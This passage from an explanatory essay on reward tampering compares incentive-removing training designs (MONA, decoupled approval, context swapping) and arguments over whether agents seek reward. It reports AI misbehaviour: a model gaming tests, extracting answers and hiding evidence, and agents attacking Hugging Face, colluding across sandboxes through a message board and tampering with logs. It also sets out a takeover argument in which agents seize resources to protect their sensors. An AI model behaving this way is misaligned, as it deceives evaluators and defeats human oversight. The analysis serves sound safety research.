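Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to become valuable when agents can learn to evade detection. They imagine an agent that discovers it can make money by sending ransomware, but a scanner then catches the malicious code. If developers use the scanner's alarms as a penalty in ordinary RL, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent gets no extra approval for compressing the code unless the overseer sees a good reason for it. This holds even if she has never thought about how compression could defeat a scanner.

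Readers of the post also discussed an extension in which a weaker, trusted model makes the decisions and a stronger one learns to give advice that the weaker model approves of. A reply pointed out that if developers also train the weaker model on results, it will learn to accept whatever the stronger one suggests and will no longer limit what the stronger model can do.

Lindner mainly regrets that the project never produced a realistic demonstration. When it began, language models were too bad at long tasks for RL to train them reliably, and he expected such experiments to be much easier by 2025. The core team has since moved on to other work.

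## Does removing the incentive stop trained systems from tampering?

Everitt and colleagues use influence diagrams to show that an objective gives an agent no instrumental goal to tamper. The proofs for decoupled approval concern something else, the updates that a learning algorithm makes. Neither kind of proof describes the trained system, which is what people eventually use. Three claims therefore need separate support:

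1. The objective gives no reason to tamper.
2. The learning algorithm doesn't reinforce tampering.
3. The trained system doesn't tamper in the situations where people use it.

A design can remove the incentive to tamper without stopping the trained system from tampering. Decoupled Q-learning without its correction, for example, usually learned to tamper. For this reason, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* analyses the learning algorithm directly. It distinguishes convergence incentives, which concern the policy that training would eventually reach, from update incentives, which concern the direction in which the average update pushes the policy at each step. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update of the decoupled policy gradient never lowers expected approval if the policy is a simple mixture of two fixed behaviours.

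They add that it can be hard to tell from a program's code which function it optimizes, if any. A training program may combine several measures of error, change their weights during training, or run one optimizer inside another that optimizes a different measure.

The second claim can also be true while the third is false. In REALab, the agent with secure rewards gained nothing by moving the blocks, but it still disturbed them in 6% of episodes. A language model starts RL with habits from earlier training, and an algorithm that neither rewards nor punishes tampering won't remove them. The proofs also don't cover how a network will behave in situations unlike those it was trained on.

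A system may not tamper because it never discovers how, even when its objective and training both favour tampering. So if a system doesn't tamper in a test, that doesn't prove the design has removed the incentive.

### Incentives that the training method exposes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) draw a similar three-way distinction in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way. Krueger et al. study incentives for a system to change the data it will receive later, as when a recommender makes its users easier to predict.

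In one of their tests, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, so its reward depends on both its current action and the one before it.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more immediately but lowers the next reward by 1, so an agent that always defects earns −1/2 per step, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. Cooperation stands for any investment in an easier future, including tampering that pays off later. Krueger and colleagues set the algorithm to maximize only the present reward, so it should learn to defect. With an ordinary policy gradient, it almost always did.

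They then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning algorithms. It trains many agents in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The reward function stayed the same, and each agent still learned only from its present reward. But in large populations the agents often learned to cooperate, a long-term strategy, because those that had cooperated tended to have higher rewards when the program compared them and so were more likely to be copied.

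The effect persisted even when the program compared agents after every step, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suspected that a correlation also contributed, and tested this with Q-learning that counted only the present reward and involved no population. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. If both previous actions were equally common, cooperating would earn −1/2 on average and defecting 0. But an agent rarely changes its behaviour from one step to the next, so it mostly sees cooperation follow cooperation, which earns 0, and defection follow defection, which earns −1/2. This can bring the two estimates so close that the agent never settles on defecting. Uncorrected decoupled Q-learning went wrong for a related reason, since the agent's changing policy distorted its estimates there too.

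In a second test, which involved no rewards, a program had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best guess for each was zero. If it guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would vary less at the next step and become easier to predict. Programs trained in the ordinary way didn't exploit this, but those trained with population-based training often did.

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that when an agent improves its environment, another agent soon gets the benefit. This brought both tests close to the ordinary results, though with ten agents and a comparison after every step, cooperation still reached about 20%. Context swapping did not work in their simulated recommendation service. There, population-based training made predictions more accurate than ordinary training did, but it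 also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The faster change appeared only once accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that weak systems may show no sign of an incentive that will affect stronger ones.

These results matter for one-step methods such as MONA. Suppose a company trains twenty agents with one-step optimization and releases the one with the highest reward over whole episodes. If one of them has stumbled on a tampering strategy that takes several steps, the company will probably release that agent, even though no training update reinforced the strategy's first step. The guarantee therefore has to cover the choice of settings and of the final model as well as the training updates.

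### Could a capable agent mistake the signal for the goal?

A separate dispute is whether trained systems pursue reward at all. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne analyse an idealized agent that must infer its goal from its observations. They argue that such an agent can never distinguish the message about its goal from what the message refers to.

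The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* illustrates this with an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smile. The agent's past rewards could be explained by people smiling or by the camera's reading. Because the two have always occurred together, the agent can't tell from past experience which one produces reward. It can find out by gluing a photograph of a smiling person to the camera.

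An example with invented numbers shows when the experiment is worthwhile. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.8 a day, while the photograph earns 1 a day if the camera's reading is what counts and nothing otherwise. Trying the photograph for one day loses 0.8 if the camera explanation is wrong. If it is right and the agent has 1,000 days left, switching to the photograph gains 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. The agent should therefore run the test if it thinks the camera explanation has even a 0.4% chance of being right. An agent that cares only about today would need to be 80% sure.

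Once the photograph works, the agent has a reason to stop anyone from removing it. Cohen and his co-authors conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would use ever more resources to protect its sensors and would leave too little for people. Their argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent can think of explanations for what it observes at least as well as a person can.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more and acts rationally on the result.
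3. It has no strong built-in bias against the explanation that the signal itself is the goal.
4. Testing that explanation costs little.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions give the agent a reason to intervene, and the last two imply that people couldn't stop it. The third assumption seems doubtful for an agent that has only dealt with a chessboard, since it would have to imagine a computer outside the game. The assumption is more plausible for an agent that knows a lot about cameras, computers and the people who train it.

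### Reward as a way of shaping behaviour

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) rejects the premise that training produces such agents. Training uses reward to adjust a network, and the resulting system doesn't have to value reward or even represent it.

In one of Turner's examples, a person presses a button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. The network is processing information about rubbish and bins at those moments, so the update strengthens its tendency to recognize rubbish and put it away. Later the system learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, training would make it more likely to press the button again and less likely to clear up rubbish. A system that cares about clearing up rubbish would therefore leave the button alone, for the same reason a TI-considering agent would.

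Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for agents that seek anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people mainly pursue other aims.

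Turner also doubts that convergence theorems apply to real agents. The theorems assume that an agent explores its options exhaustively and so finds any action that brings a huge reward, even one as harmful as taking an addictive drug on the other side of the world. An agent that tried everything in the real world would soon destroy itself.

In 2023 Turner limited the essay's scope to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. Turner later withdrew one of the essay's arguments in a post on his website, TurnTrout. The argument assumed that systems wouldn't know about reward early in training, so reward-seeking would have no chance to take hold. But language models are trained on text about reward before RL begins, including claims that clever AI systems always seek it, and they might act accordingly. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022,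 but still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce it spontaneously.

By the post's criteria, a published experiment would count against this prediction only if it showed a system that prefers a higher reward to completing the task when it can't have both, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and the behaviour would have to come from standard RL, without instructions or demonstrations that encouraged it.

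### What each view implies for the designs

The two positions are largely compatible. Cohen and his co-authors describe what a capable reward-maximizer would do, while Turner doubts that training will usually produce one.

Turner's objection hardly matters for some of the designs. A current-RF agent with an explicit planner scores each predicted state using a reward function its designers gave it. Because the planning program contains this objective, training doesn't have to instill it, and an influence diagram is a good guide to what the agent will try to do.

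The objection is much stronger for a neural network trained by trial and error. Turner advises researchers to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximize and to ask instead what kind of thinking training reinforces. On this view, we can infer little about the trained network from a proof about optimal policies. The objection does less to weaken the case for decoupled approval and MONA, because they also change which actions receive credit. A method that never reinforces tampering is useful whether or not the network ends up valuing reward.

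If Cohen and his co-authors are right, designs that treat the goal as a hidden fact depend heavily on what their designers build in. A direct learning agent treats feedback as evidence about the intended reward function because its hand-written likelihood rules out the possibility that feedback is the goal. That likelihood is the kind of strong bias that Cohen and his co-authors' third assumption excludes. A network that learns its own interpretation of feedback would not have this protection.

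One-step optimization challenges Cohen and colleagues' fourth assumption, because an agent that doesn't count later rewards gains less from an experiment relative to what it gives up. In the numerical example, shortening the horizon from 1,000 days to one raised the required probability from 0.4% to 80%. Cohen and colleagues discuss this approach, along with imitation learning, risk aversion and others, but have concerns about all of them.

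### Cheating by language models

Early evidence from language models suggested that outright tampering was rare. In 2024, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* trained versions of its model Claude on a sequence of tasks that began with flattery and ended with a chance to edit the reward function. Turner reports that the model edited the function in 8 of 33,000 trials and counts the result as support for the 2022 essay. But these models were much weaker than today's, and even a rate this low can matter if a company runs a system millions of times.

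By 2026, cheating had become common enough to spoil measurements. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the testing software, extracted answers it wasn't meant to see, and tried to hide what it had done. According to R&D World, OpenAI's own documentation for the model also describes cases of cheating and fabricated research results.

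METR tried to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The Decoder puts the top of the range at more than 270 hours, about 24 times as long, and adds that METR trusts none of these figures. The gap shows how much undetected cheating can raise a score, and training on such a score uncritically would strongly reinforce cheating.

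Most of what the model did was gaming rather than tampering, since it exploited weaknesses in the tests without changing how they assigned scores. Hiding the evidence comes closer to tampering because it affects the evaluators' judgment. METR's post needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff, so it may leave out relevant details, though its main finding is unflattering to OpenAI.

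The model also had no reward to gain from cheating, because METR's scores were not used to train it. Redesigning the objective for that test would therefore have changed nothing. The behaviour must have come from earlier training or from the way the model interpreted the task. Earlier training may have rewarded similar shortcuts or taught a general persistence that the model misapplied.

A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators learned in a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scorer accept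 their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the motive the investigators reconstructed was to understand how the scorer worked.

If the score counts as the agents' reward, altering the logs the scorer relies on would be input tampering. Investigating the scorer also resembles the experiment with the photograph, because in both cases an agent tries to find out what really produces its score. But the agents in this incident may have treated a high score as their assigned task rather than valuing it for its own sake. Turner warns that even a model that writes about getting more reward may only be using loose language, imitating texts about AI, or treating reward as a means to something else.

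The incident doesn't refute Turner's prediction either. It involved attempts to influence the scoring, but a single evaluation can't show how often agents would choose reward over the task in varied settings. It also matters whether ordinary RL produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The records may also need checking, since noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed.

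None of these evaluations compared a redesigned objective with an ordinary one, so we can't tell from them whether the designs would have helped. But they show that developers have to test the third claim separately, including when the system has no reward to gain.

### When the diagram is wrong

The Hugging Face incident also shows the danger of leaving an arrow out of an influence diagram. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, closed computing environments that keep programs apart, but they communicated through an unauthorized message board. A diagram of a single isolated agent would omit the arrow from one agent's actions to what another agent knows.

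That omission could weaken a guarantee about one-step optimization. Suppose one agent alters a file for some harmless reason, and another finds that the altered file raises its score. The second agent can exploit the change in a single step, so one-step training would reinforce the exploit even though neither agent had to plan the whole sequence. A diagram of one agent's successive decisions wouldn't show this problem.

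Designers also have to decide what counts as one action. For a language model, it could be a word, a computer command or a finished task. The choice is even harder when a model delegates, as in a mode of GPT-5.6 that R&D World describes as handing out work to subagents. If a diagram represents the whole operation as one decision, anything the subagents do to the scorer happens inside that decision, so the diagram has no intermediate step that designers could remove from the objective. If each subagent gets its own decision node, the single-agent theorem no longer applies directly.

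Offline training, which uses a fixed set of recorded data, appears to avoid many of these difficulties. Uesato and colleagues describe a version of current-RF optimization that first learns a model of the world and a reward function from recorded data, then trains the agent entirely inside that model. The agent's actions in the simulation can't alter the real reward process, so the diagram for this stage correctly has no arrow from those actions to the reward function.

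The arrow returns when developers release the system, record what happens and train its successor on the new data. Krueger and colleagues point out that offline training is a common way to hide an incentive, but that it can fail if developers don't understand what keeps the incentive hidden. For instance, developers might repeatedly keep whichever version best predicts its own users. Like population-based training, this could favour systems that make their users predictable.

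A system's influence can do harm even if the system has no incentive to exert it. Krueger and colleagues cite a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma, who had done well because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the prediction to treat these patients less, it would remove the cause of their good results. The model has no incentive to bring this about, so an analysis of its incentives would not reveal the harm.

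### Keeping the reasoning out of the grade

One current practice resembles removing a path from an objective. OpenAI stated in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that automated graders don't see a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, during RL. If graders read this text, training could teach the model to write reasoning that looks good, making it harder for people to spot a plan to cheat.

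One can interpret this rule as deleting the arrow from the chain of thought to the grade in an influence diagram. The rule only partly resembles a path-specific objective, though. A path-specific objective removes an effect by simulating what would have happened without it, whereas this rule withholds information from the grader.

A longer path also remains, because the chain of thought affects the answer and the answer affects the grade. Training can therefore still reinforce reasoning that leads to a successful cheat. The rule does remove the direct reward for disguising that reasoning, which gives people a better chance of noticing it. But this benefit depends on the rest of the training process. If developers keep only the models whose chain of thought shows no signs of cheating, they restore a path from the reasoning to the outcome of training, and may select models that hide their cheating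 well.
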